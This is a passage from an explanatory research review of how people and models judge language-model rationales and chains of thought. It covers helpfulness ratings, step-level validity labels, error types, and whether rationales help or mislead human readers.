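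Li and colleagues also report that human ratings of helpful and harmful knowledge correlated with the paper's effect-based scores, with coefficients between 0.52 and 1.00. But they used only 20 samples and don't say whether the raters knew how the knowledge had affected the model's answer.

### Why the helpfulness rates differ

The 93% is the fair comparison for self-talk's 40% because both figures cover only texts that corrected the model's answer, though the studies still differ in several ways.

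| | Self-talk | Generated knowledge prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | GPT-2 and similar models, ConceptNet, COMeT | GPT-3 |
| Method of generation | Fixed openings, up to 10 tokens added | Five worked examples, up to 64 tokens |
| Tasks rated | Five, including two with only two options | Two, with 8 and 12 options |
| Annotators | Three crowd workers per text | Two experts |
| Meaning of "helpful" | Adds helpful information for solving the question | Supports the correct answer, directly or indirectly |

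The evidence is strongest for the generator, though it concerns accuracy, not human ratings. When Liu and colleagues used self-talk's openings with GPT-3, T5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 39.89% to 45.37%. Their own method reached 47.26%. The same openings had lowered accuracy on that task with the older models, so changing the model seems to have mattered more than changing the method. The generator's size also mattered. On NumerSense, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, raised accuracy by 10.5 points, and a version with 6.7 billion raised it by 5.0. Versions with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly the size of the largest GPT-2) or fewer brought no significant improvement.

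T5's selection of statements probably explains little of the second study's results. The statements it rejected were only slightly less factual and helpful than those it selected, which suggests that most of GPT-3's statements were already good.

Chance corrections may explain part of the gap, although neither paper tests this. On a two-option question, any change away from a wrong answer is a correction, even if the text only disturbed the scores. With eight or twelve options, a random change would rarely produce the right answer. On WinoGrande, self-talk's clarifications left average accuracy almost unchanged whatever their source, so corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out, as they would if the disturbances were random. This explanation fits the low helpfulness rates on self-talk's two-option tasks, which averaged about 27% on WinoGrande and 21% on PIQA, a set of questions about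 everyday physical tasks. It fits less well with the questions about time, which can have many more options but still had an average helpfulness rate of only 25%.

The questions also differ in how easily people can see that a text supports the answer. A statement containing the right number plainly supports a NumerSense answer, and each QASC question was built from two facts that together answer it. What would count as support is often less obvious in a puzzle about two people's motives.

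Finally, the two groups of annotators were answering different questions. Under their guidelines, the experts saw the correct answer and counted a statement as helpful even if it only stated that answer. One such statement, for a sentence with "five" left out, was "You take the subway back and forth to work five days a week". Crowd workers who rejected trivial knowledge might have rejected this too. Nobody had crowd workers and experts rate the same texts, or had one group rate texts from GPT-2 and GPT-3 side by side, so the published results don't show how much each cause contributed to the gap.

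### Good explanations with wrong answers

A text that people find helpful can also accompany a wrong answer. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, studied this with true-or-false questions. Their system asks GPT-3 to explain why a claim is true and also why it is false, and then to explain those explanations in the same way. For "War cannot have a tie", one explanation on the "true" side is that a war always has a victor and a loser. The system keeps only branches that end in a claim on which GPT-3 is consistent, meaning that it accepts the claim and rejects its negation, or the reverse. It gives each such claim E a weight for how strongly GPT-3 believes it:

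w_E = [p(True | E) − p(True | not E)] / [p(True | E) + p(True | not E)]

If GPT-3 assigned "True" a probability of 0.8 for the claim and 0.2 for its negation, the weight would be 0.6. A smaller model identifies which claims support or contradict one another. A solver then marks every claim, including the original one, as true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

Six experts in language processing rated the explanations that the system had accepted as true, for 50 questions it answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly. A set of explanations got the top rating only if every explanation in it met the criterion. Agreement among the experts was substantial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (this statistic also corrects for chance).

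Over 99% of the explanations were fully grammatical whether the answer was right or wrong, so readers couldn't use grammar to tell which answers were right. When the answer was wrong, 42% of the explanations were still fully factual, and 23% were fully helpful for reaching the right answer.

Jung and colleagues note that many of these questions had no clear answer, so the explanations could make a good case for the answer the benchmark counted as wrong. This may account for much of the 42%, but it seems less likely to account for the 23%, since those explanations pointed toward the benchmark's answer. The smaller model may have connected the claims differently from the experts. The solver penalizes rejecting the original claim if, in its constraints, an accepted explanation supports that claim. A system that accepts several such explanations and still rejects the claim has probably missed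 the support that people saw, or given more weight to something else.

The study didn't compare answers with and without the explanations, so it doesn't measure their effect on predictions. GPT-3.5 showed a similar mismatch without any solver. Li and colleagues inspected 20 of its chain-of-thought answers on each of two tasks. On WinoGrande, 25% contained correct knowledge but a wrong final answer. The figure was 35% on HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that a grave was not large enough for the body but still drew the wrong conclusion.

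### What T5 may have used

The 93% doesn't show that T5 drew the inferences that the experts saw in the statements, because the experts' labels could match the changes in T5's answers closely even if T5 only copied numbers. In NumerSense, a statement that supports the right number usually contains it. For example, the guidelines give "Arachnids have eight legs" as support for the answer that spiders have eight. A person would reach that answer by recalling that spiders are arachnids, but a model that copied the number would give the same answer. "A game of chess has two outcomes" is harmful in the guidelines because the correct answer is three, and a model that copied the number would answer "two".

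Some published examples suggest that the model did more than copy an answer from the generated statement. For "the word children means [blank] or more kids", the statement "The word child means one kid" raised T5's probability for "two" from 0.35 to 0.91, although the only number in the statement is "one". But Liu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and didn't count how often such cases occurred.

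Their control experiments show that a text can help a model without giving a reason for the answer. On CommonsenseQA, they replaced the knowledge statements with GPT-3's bare answers to the questions, and T5's accuracy rose from 39.89% to 51.84%, compared with 47.26% with knowledge statements. On QASC, text that GPT-3 wrote by continuing the question produced about three-quarters of the gain from knowledge statements. The content still mattered. Random sentences had little effect on QASC and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 18 points. On NumerSense and QASC, knowledge statements helped more than bare answers.

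Even a rate of 100% would not measure faithfulness. GPT-3 wrote the statements and T5 gave the answers, so each statement was an input to T5, not a report of T5's computation. A researcher could test whether T5 relied on the inference from arachnids to spiders by replacing the statement about arachnids with "Octopuses have eight arms". If T5 changed its answer to "eight" just as readily, that inference would not explain the change.

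### Altered rationales with a 2026 model

Helpfulness ratings may become less informative as models write more polished rationales. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 360 generated rationales, and it labelled all but one helpful. A person checked the exception and judged it helpful too. A model did nearly all of this rating, but if people gave similar ratings, the ratings would vary too little to compare with any effect the rationales had on answers.

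Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, altered the rationales instead. Like the earlier studies, theirs compares a model's reaction to a text with a person's. One call to DeepSeek V4 Flash proposes an answer and a rationale. A second call, the verifier, receives source passages and the proposed answer, gives a final answer and decides whether the evidence supports it. Zhang and Wu kept the passages and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the rationale, using 400 questions that require combining several facts.

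The original rationales made almost no difference to accuracy. On one dataset it was 51.5% without a rationale and 52.0% with one, and on the other two it was one point lower with the rationale. Changing a key fact in the rationale, or making it point to another answer, changed the verdict about support in 34% to 55% of cases and the final answer in 2% to 30%. Harmless rewording changed the verdict in at most 4% of cases, and running the same input again changed it in 1.5%, so neither wording nor chance explains the changes in verdict.

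The verifier's prompt told it to check the rationale, and the size of the effect depended on that instruction. Without it, the altered rationales changed 10% to 22% of verdicts. The verifier also received a proposed answer, which makes the final answer less likely to change. When Zhang and Wu withheld the proposed answer on one dataset, altered rationales changed the final answer in 13% to 22% of cases and the verdict in 50% to 60%.

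An annotator who didn't know the model's verdicts then judged a small sample chosen to include informative cases. For 20 altered rationales that had led the model to withdraw its support, the annotator agreed in 19 that the output was unsupported. But for 10 that the model had continued to accept, the annotator rejected the output or marked it unclear in 9. The second group is tiny, and the researchers picked it for diagnosis, so 9 out of 10 is not an estimate of how often such verifiers go wrong.

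Altered rationales affected other models very differently. A Qwen model changed its verdict in about three-quarters of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 28%, and a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family in only 2% to 8%. Zhang and Wu suggest that the R1 model may have worked out the support directly from the passages, but say it could also have ignored the rationale.

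## Validity judged for whole chains and for single steps

Researchers can ask people directly whether a chain supports an answer, even if the chain doesn't affect any model. Jhamtani and Clark did this with their dataset, eQASC, which contains 98,780 two-sentence chains for the correct answers to 9,980 questions from QASC, the school science set introduced earlier. Three crowd workers judged each chain, and by majority vote 25,947 chains (26%) were valid.

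A search engine found the chains by matching words. The system retrieved 20 sentences that shared words with the question and answer, then four partner sentences for each. A partner had to contain a word from the question or answer that the first sentence lacked, and a word from the first sentence that was not in the question or answer. The system discarded pairs that did not mention both the question and the answer, and kept up to ten pairs with the highest search scores. For a question about what can cause a forest fire, with the answer "static electricity", the sentences "Static electricity can cause sparks" and "Sparks can start a forest fire" meet these conditions, and the word "sparks" links them.

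This procedure makes most candidates look connected, whether or not they support the answer. Another question asks what amphibians easily absorb, and the answer is chemicals. The workers' instructions give "Light, easily absorbed" and "a flashlight converts chemical energy into light energy" as an example of a bad explanation. The second sentence shares "light" with the first and "chemical" with the answer, so the wording connects, but neither sentence is about amphibians.

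### Validity as entailment

Jhamtani and Clark turn each question and answer into one statement, such as "Static electricity can cause a forest fire". A valid chain must entail that statement by the reasonable-person standard described earlier, not by formal logic. They instruct workers to imagine explaining the answer to a friend or in an exam, and to ignore small grammatical errors.

This standard admits some loose inferences. One example of a good explanation in the instructions concludes that ground shaking is very deadly because earthquakes are very deadly and cause the ground to shake. This doesn't strictly follow, since earthquakes might kill in some other way. The instructions are stricter about another pair of facts, that calcite forms limestone and that deposition forms sedimentary rocks. Workers were to reject this pair because it omits the fact that limestone is sedimentary.

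Background knowledge also affects whether people judge a chain valid. Jhamtani and Clark note that people may accept "proteins are in nuclei" because cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, yet reject "particulates are in ozone" because smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog. The two arguments have the same form, but only the first has a true conclusion. Since workers saw the correct answer while judging, they may have been lenient with chains that supported it weakly.

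Two workers agreed on whether a chain was valid 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.37 because most chains were invalid. Two people who each randomly labelled 26% of chains valid would agree about 62% of the time.

The 26% may also exclude pairs in which one sentence alone was enough to justify the answer. Workers could choose an option saying so, which the form labelled "Yes" but the paper describes as a kind of "no". The published counts may follow the paper's description and leave these pairs out.

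The same judgments give quite different rates depending on which chains a researcher counts. The last three rows of the table cover the test questions.

| What is counted | Share valid |
|---|---|
| All candidate chains | 26% |
| The first chain for each question, ranked by search score | 47% |
| The first chain for each question, ranked by a trained classifier | 55% |
| Questions with at least one valid chain among the candidates | 76% |

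A variant of Jhamtani and Clark's classifier ranked a valid chain first for only 54% of questions, mainly because the search did not always find a valid chain. When they added a chain already known to be good to each question's candidates, the figure rose to 82%. Workers accepted only 9.5% of 998 chains for questions from OpenBookQA, for which the collection searched may contain no suitable pair of sentences.

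Jhamtani and Clark also ranked chains by how much each one raised a question-answering model's probability of the correct answer, which is a form of predictive effect. Given a random pair of chains, one that people had judged valid and one they had judged invalid, this method scored the valid one higher 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The search score did so 74% of the time and the trained classifier 87%. The researchers suggest that the model did poorly because every candidate chain was at least partly relevant.

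### A credible reason does not have to be the model's reason

eQASC is meant to give users a credible reason why an answer is correct. Jhamtani and Clark do not claim that the chains improve accuracy.

That aim does not require faithfulness. The system receives the correct answer and then searches for support, so the chain is not meant to describe how any model found the answer. Someone who doubts that static electricity can cause a forest fire can check the two sentences and the inference between them. The sentences support the answer equally well whether it came from a language model, a textbook or a guess. Faithfulness would matter if the person wanted to know whether to trust the model's next answer, since the model may have guessed correctly by luck.

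However, a deployed system would not know which answer is correct. The dataset treats every chain for a wrong option as invalid by definition, and the 26% covers only chains for correct answers, so that figure doesn't show how often a search would find a convincing pair of sentences for a wrong answer.

### Labelling each step of a chain of thought

A single verdict on a chain of thought doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people label every sentence separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, covers chains from GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2, three language models from 2022 and 2023. The questions include multi-hop ones based on Wikipedia, yes-or-no questions that require unstated knowledge, questions about sport, and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week.

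Annotators first decide whether a step is relevant to the question, then whether it introduces a fact, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both. For a fact, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and record whether each one supports it fully or partially, contradicts it, or does neither. For an inference, they decide whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps.

One question from the pilot round is whether it is plausible that "Jamison Crowder changed direction in the backfield". The table breaks down the model's answer. Jacovi and colleagues mark only the error in the first step, and the other entries in the table come from applying their rules.

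| Step | Relevant? | Fact or inference? | Supported by evidence? | Follows from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jamison Crowder is a baseball player." | Yes | Fact | No | Does not apply |
| "Changing direction in the backfield is part of American football." | Yes | Fact | Yes | Does not apply |
| "So the answer is no." | Yes | Inference | Does not apply | Yes |

Crowder plays American football, so the sentence is plausible and the model's answer is wrong. Annotators still mark the last step as valid because they assume that all stated facts are true when they judge an inference. Another pilot chain has true facts but an invalid inference. It states that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, then concludes that a black widow would have use for peaches.

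Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check claims against paragraphs in one task and judge the logic in another, because checking a claim can interfere with thinking about the argument. Five annotators from a pool of 13 labelled each item and wrote a reason for every label.

### Facts failed more often than inferences

The dataset has 1,226 chains. The researchers set aside 224 of them (18%) in which at least one step had no label chosen by three or more of the five annotators. The remaining 1,002 chains contain 3,360 steps. Of these chains, 200 (20%) were fully correct, meaning that every fact had full support and every inference followed. With the excluded chains counted, the share would be 16% if all of them were flawed and 35% if all were correct.

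Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. The disputed chains were longer on average, as one would expect, since each extra step gives annotators another chance to disagree. Calculations and units were a source of disagreement in 42% of the disputed inferences. For facts, annotators often differed over how much general knowledge they could add to the evidence, or over the boundaries between labels.

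| | Facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that passed | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| Chains with at least one failure | 77.3% | 18.5% |

The chains' facts were clearly weaker than their inferences. The bottom row, together with the 20% of chains that were fully correct, implies that only about 3% of chains failed on an inference alone. Nearly all steps (98.6%) were relevant.

A factual step can be true even when annotators find no support for it. Annotators found no support for 38.6% of the factual steps, and Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of these themselves. They judged 21 to be true and 19 to be false. For 13 of the true ones, the evidence was on topic but a reader needed further knowledge to confirm the claim, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs.

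If that small sample is representative, about 20% of all factual steps were true but unsupported. Adding them to the 43.8% would bring the share of true facts to about 64%, before counting any true claims with only partial support. The 20% rate for whole chains therefore covers only fully documented chains. A well-informed reader would accept a larger share, though the published figures don't show how much larger.

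### How errors multiply

One bad step can make a chain invalid because the conclusion depends on all the steps that lead to it. In the example about Crowder, the second and third steps are fine, but they give a reader no reason to accept the answer "no" if the first step is false. However, Jacovi and colleagues don't count a chain as incorrect just because it contains an irrelevant step.

If each of n necessary steps is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that the whole chain is right is

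P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

If each step in a ten-step chain has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The same set of chains could therefore score 95% when judged by step and about 60% when judged by whole chain.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misunderstands a question may make several mistakes in one chain and none in the next. With ten-step chains and an average step accuracy of 95%, the share of fully correct chains could range from 50%, if no chain had more than one error, to 95%, if 5% of chains had every step wrong and the rest had no errors. The 60% expected under independence lies between these limits.

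The formula comes fairly close for REVEAL. An average chain has about 1.98 factual steps and 1.25 inferences, so independent errors would give

0.438^1.98 × 0.875^1.25 ≈ 0.17

The actual share was 20%. This is only a rough check, because chain lengths vary and the calculation uses averages.

Annotators' mistakes compound in the same way. If an annotator wrongly rejected 5% of good steps, a perfect ten-step chain would have a 40% chance of having at least one step wrongly rejected. Requiring three of five annotators to agree makes such errors less likely, but it doesn't help when a misleading instruction or a common misconception affects most annotators.

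### Kinds of error, and steps that add nothing

A chain can be poor without being invalid, and a list of error types makes that easier to see. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, use nine:

- Grammar: the wording is faulty.
- Factuality: details do not match the text supplied with the question.
- Hallucination: the step brings in outside information that is irrelevant or wrong.
- Redundancy: the information may be true, but the answer does not require it.
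- Repetition: the step paraphrases an earlier one.
- Missing step: the chain lacks something it needs to reach the answer.
- Coherency: steps contradict each other or do not form a consistent account.
- Commonsense: the model lacks everyday knowledge, such as that all ducks are birds.
- Arithmetic: a calculation is wrong.

Repetition and redundancy do not invalidate an argument, but an arithmetic error usually does. A missing step may also invalidate it, depending on whether readers can supply the step. Golovneva and colleagues use "factuality" for the criterion that Lee and Hockenmaier call "groundedness".

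One GPT-3 chain contains several true statements but doesn't use the clue needed to answer the question. Shelley, who is from Virginia, is visiting the city with the famous market where people throw fish, and the question is whether she will be near the Pacific this weekend. GPT-3 answers no. Its chain correctly places Virginia on the East Coast and the Pacific on the West Coast, but then states that a city with a famous market could be anywhere in the world. A reader who recognizes the market as Seattle's would see the error.

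Five expert annotators rated GPT-3 chains for these errors, both step by step and as a whole. Golovneva and colleagues chose experts over crowd workers because the task was mentally demanding. They used the ratings to test a set of automatic scores, which they also tested on errors they had planted in good chains. The test statistic runs from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning flawed chains always scored worse than sound ones. For the error type the scores detected best, the top result was between 0.79 and 1.00 on each set of planted errors, but only between 0.54 and 0.82 on each set of errors people had marked. Real errors seem harder to detect than planted ones. The automatic "faithfulness" score measures only how closely the steps resemble the supplied text.

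*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reduces the list to two properties. A step is correct if its conclusion follows from the premises within it and is consistent with what came before. It is informative if it provides new information that helps to derive the answer. In the fungus example, a model could insert "Mushrooms are a kind of fungus" between "Fungus grows in moist places" and "The inside of a cave is often moist". The extra step would be correct but uninformative, because it does not help to derive the answer "cave".

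In an example from Prasad and colleagues, a model is asked what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth and correctly answers Earth's gravity, but its reasoning is flawed. It first writes that the Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet, so both are planets. This is false, and it would not help answer the question even if it were true. The model then writes that gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth, without having established that the Moon orbits Earth.

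To measure informativeness, they apply the log-probability difference described earlier to one step at a time, given the steps before it, and call the result the step's information gain. The calculation uses the chain's own answer even when that answer is wrong, so a step can be informative in this sense and still mislead readers.

Prasad and colleagues follow Golovneva and colleagues in scoring a chain by its worst step. This rule works better for judging correctness than informativeness. In their tests, only 72.7% of human-written chains had a positive gain at every step, so more than a quarter of these good chains contained a step that made the answer no easier to predict. People include definitions and reminders that a reader may need but that may not help a model predict the answer.

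The two properties also account for only part of what people mean by quality. The association between the correctness score and the experts' overall ratings, on the same scale from −1 to 1, was 0.36 for school mathematics problems and 0.22 for questions about short passages.

### Puzzles with a familiar answer

More recent step-by-step checks show models recalling an argument that doesn't fit the question. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) turns 25 well-known puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. One riddle asks how a dog crossed a river without a bridge and without getting wet, and the usual answer is that the river was frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog crosses without getting "a single fur wet". A later version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

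Annotators analysed 50 chains, ten from each of five open models. They treated each sentence as a step and judged its premise and conclusion separately. They labelled a step a "deductive failure" if it had a true premise but a bad conclusion, a "compounded failure" if both were false, and "fortuitous correctness" if a flawed premise led to a correct conclusion. Sentences that only restate a clue or an earlier finding have their own category, because they contain no inference to judge.

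About half the steps (46% to 51%, depending on the model) were sound, and roughly 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. Fortuitous correctness accounted for less than 6%. The paper does not make clear whether people or an automatic evaluator based on GPT-4o assigned these labels. The evaluator matched the human labels 71% of the time.

If 30% of steps failed independently, only 3% of ten-step chains would have no failures. Yet the five models answered between 22% and 50% of the variants correctly. Unless the failures were concentrated in certain chains, many correct answers must have come with flawed reasoning.

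These step labels provide little evidence about current models, because the five models tested were all older or fairly small: Llama 3.1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and InternLM. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested stronger models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people checked only the final answers of those models. They marked o3 correct on 60% of the variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 58%.

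### When a trace has hundreds of steps

Reasoning models write much longer texts before they answer, often with abandoned attempts and restarts. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that traces from one such model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 steps on competition mathematics problems. Even if each step were right 99% of the time, only about 1% of traces that long would be free of errors. Requiring every step to be right would therefore reject almost every trace, including many in which the model later corrects its mistakes.

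Lee and colleagues represent a trace as a graph. Each step is a node with a label such as "reasoning", "planning" or "assumption", and arrows connect it to earlier steps that it uses, checks or contradicts. Following the arrows to the final answer shows which errors the answer depends on.

In traces from three reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no effect on the final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. An error count is therefore a poor measure of a long trace's validity. It is more useful to extract the steps that the answer depends on and judge whether they are sound.

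Annotators also need to know a step's purpose before they can judge it. A model may assume something false in order to derive a contradiction, and marking the assumption as an error would penalize a legitimate method. A remark such as "That seems straightforward" contains no claim about the problem. A model may also replace a step soon after writing it. When the models in this study explicitly corrected themselves, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were correct. An annotator who judged only the original steps would miss this improvement, but it would also be wrong to assume that every replaced step was incorrect.

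Four of the study's researchers labelled the structure of 31 traces, about 2,100 steps in all, and agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.89 for the type of step and 0.92 for the connections. Language models labelled the structure of the other 1,260 traces, and another model judged whether the steps were correct, with people checking samples. Compared with the human labels, the automatic labels for connections scored 0.646, where 1 means every connection was found and no false ones were added. A missed connection can make an error look unused when the answer did depend on it, so the 79.6% may be too high.

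Researchers rely on models largely because human annotation takes so long. Jacovi and colleagues report that annotating a step took five to ten minutes. At that pace, one person would need 38 to 76 hours to annotate a 456-step trace, and REVEAL used five people per step.

The graph also records only what the text presents as support. An abandoned step may have no path to the answer in the graph but still have influenced what the model generated after it.

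## Whether a chain helps or misleads the person who reads it

Crowd workers often like a language model's explanation at least as much as one that a person wrote. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 explain correct answers from three datasets that already contained human explanations. CoS-E and ECQA contain explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA questions, and those in ECQA also cover why the other options are wrong. e-SNLI contains explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Three workers compared GPT-3's explanation with the human one for each of 250 items per task.

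| Human explanations from | Preferred GPT-3 | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% |

GPT-3 had a clear advantage only over CoS-E, which contains many ungrammatical explanations. Its results also depended on good examples in the prompt. For the results in the table, the prompts contained explanations the researchers had written carefully. When the prompts contained explanations from the datasets instead, workers preferred GPT-3's version only 44.8% of the time for CoS-E, 34.4% for ECQA and 24.8% for e-SNLI.

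Workers also rated explanations one at a time. GPT-3's explanations scored close to the maximum for grammar, factual accuracy and generality, but much lower for giving new information and supporting the answer. Most of the rating questions were yes-or-no, and some of the average scores are negative, so a "yes" apparently counted as 1 and a "no" as −1. If so, workers found new information in GPT-3's explanations about 55% of the time, compared with 80% for ECQA's. They judged that GPT-3's explanations supported the answer about 75% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 45% on the sentence pairs.

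Workers could accept an explanation that taught them nothing. Their overall judgments of acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and least with new information (0.05). For example, one question asks what results from applying for a job, and the answer is "being employed". GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". ECQA's explanation mentions the interview in between, but two of the three workers preferred GPT-3's.

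All three workers accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs. When Wiegreffe and colleagues generated four more explanations for each item, at least one of the five was accepted by all three workers for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs. They then trained a filter on the workers' judgments to pick out good explanations, and the ones it picked also scored better for new information and support.

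The researchers always gave GPT-3 the correct answer, because people in pilot studies were biased against explanations of answers they disagreed with. The ratings therefore don't show how people react when GPT-3 explains its own wrong answers. The ratings also aren't evidence of faithfulness, since GPT-3 could write competitive explanations for correct answers that it had failed to give on its own.

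### Rationales that only state the answer

GPT-3's explanation about the job does little more than restate the question and answer as a sentence. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same fault in human-written rationales and reports that 93% of ECQA's rationales gave additional information that could help answer the question, while only 12% of CoS-E's did.

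ECQA's rationales were clearly better, but the exact shares are uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 88% for ECQA and implies 7% for CoS-E. In the main comparison, three crowd workers saw both rationales for each of 120 questions, and the shares were 85.8% for ECQA and 30.0% for CoS-E. Separately, one of the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales and found background knowledge in 141 (12%).

The shares also changed when workers compared the human rationales for the same 120 questions with ones generated by T5. In that comparison, workers found background knowledge in about 63% of ECQA's rationales and 46% of CoS-E's. CoS-E's rationales may have looked better beside T5's than beside ECQA's, although differences between workers could also have contributed.

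A rationale leaks the answer if a reader can pick the right option without seeing the question. Workers could do this with 43% of CoS-E's rationales and 78% of ECQA's. Any good explanation of why the answer is "cave" will mention caves, so leaking is a problem only when the rationale does nothing else. This was true of about 45% of CoS-E's rationales, such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book. Another 44% neither leaked the answer nor gave any background knowledge. A misspelled sentence about rivers flowing through valleys appeared 119 times and seemed valid for only one question.

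Workers could recognize an uninformative rationale when asked to consider what a reader needs. Sun and colleagues wrote rationales that only restated the question and answer, then asked workers which rationale they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary knowledge, such as a child. For CoS-E, workers rejected both the original and the restatement in 92% of cases. For ECQA, they chose the original in 73% of cases and the restatement in 9%.

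An empty rationale can also distort measured utility. Suppose a reader doesn't know where fungus grows, and the rationale is "You will find fungus growing in a cave". The reader will probably choose "cave", and the experiment will record an improvement, although the rationale gave no reason the reader could check. If the model had chosen "toenails", the same kind of rationale could have led the reader to a wrong answer. With such rationales, the reader's accuracy would depend mostly on how often the model is right and how readily people copy it.

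Leaked answers help models in the same way. Sun and colleagues trained a T5 model to answer questions with CoS-E's rationales in its input. It answered 96% of questions correctly when the rationale leaked the answer and gave no background knowledge. When the rationale gave background knowledge without leaking the answer, it answered 71% correctly, though only 59 questions had such rationales.

### Answering before and after reading a rationale

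*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how a rationale affects people's own accuracy. Crowd workers answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The questions came from OpenBookQA and from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated facts. The researchers avoided CommonsenseQA because people were already better at it than the models of the time, so rationales could teach them little. Five workers answered each question, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller T5 models.

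Joshi and colleagues called a rationale "useful" if people answered incorrectly before reading it and correctly afterwards. They called it "unsure" if people were right both times, because those people may have known the answer already. They called all other rationales "not useful", which combines useless rationales that left a wrong answer wrong with misleading ones that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Li and colleagues' labels for the effect of knowledge on models, described earlier, separate these two outcomes.

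| Questions and model | Useful | Unsure | Not useful (useless or misleading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 | 20.30% | 53.93% | 25.76% |
| StrategyQA, T5-3B | 18.12% | 46.72% | 35.15% |
| StrategyQA, T5-large | 15.06% | 40.82% | 44.10% |
| OpenBookQA, all three models | 15.26% | 29.85% | 54.88% |

These shares aren't enough to show whether the rationales helped overall. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that became right minus the share that became wrong, and the table doesn't give the share that became wrong. Across the three models on StrategyQA, 17.83% of rationales were useful and 35.00% were not. Accuracy could have risen by about 18 points if none of the 35.00% were misleading, or fallen by about 17 if all of them were. For GPT-3 alone, the result could be anything from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 5.

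A rationale could be false and still count as useful. One question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the early twentieth century. According to the rationale, the movement began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The first date is badly wrong, but readers still correctly answered "yes", perhaps because the dates implied that the movement was already under way when he was born. Another question asks whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. According to the rationale, the two had recorded together and Atkins had a reputation as a good friend. The correct answer is "no", but readers answered incorrectly.

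The less accurate model wrote the more useful rationales. T5-large answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%. But people were right on 56% of questions after reading T5-large's rationales, compared with 74% after reading GPT-3's. These last two figures are the sums of the "useful" and "unsure" shares for each model.

On individual questions, too, the category of a rationale had almost no association with whether the model answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Joshi and colleagues measured an association of 0.035 for StrategyQA and 0.022 for OpenBookQA. A model can choose the right answer and give a rationale that supports a different one. And when a good rationale accompanies a right answer, the reader may have already known the answer, in which case the rationale counts as "unsure".

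Similarity to a human-written reference rationale was no better a predictor. The researchers measured it with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a language model's internal representations. Its association with the categories, on another measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.041 for StrategyQA and 0.055 for OpenBookQA. One likely reason is that a small change, such as a different date or an added "not", can reverse a reader's conclusion while leaving most of the text the same. A reference rationale may also explain something the reader already knows and omit something they don't know.

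Workers also rated the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties, including grammar, factual validity, conciseness and new information. No single property was a good indicator of whether readers would answer correctly. Among pairs of properties, correct grammar and a leaked answer together raised the odds of a correct response the most.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether readers could apply what they learned from a rationale by showing them the rationale for one question and then asking them another. This measures the reader's knowledge of the subject, whereas simulatability measures how well the reader can predict the model's output. Some new questions rephrased the original, some reversed its answer, and some required similar reasoning. For example, the original question asked whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and a reversed version asked whether the Kremlin is bigger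 than Disneyland, which a reader who had only learned to answer "yes" would get wrong.

Useful rationales improved accuracy on the new questions, while "not useful" ones often lowered it. Part of this difference may come from how the rationales were sorted, because a rationale counted as "not useful" only if its readers had answered the original question incorrectly. The researchers also trained T5-large to write rationales that helped other models with such questions. Its share of useful rationales rose from 15% to 17%, and its share of "not useful" ones fell from 44% to 40%.

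### Planted errors and confident wording

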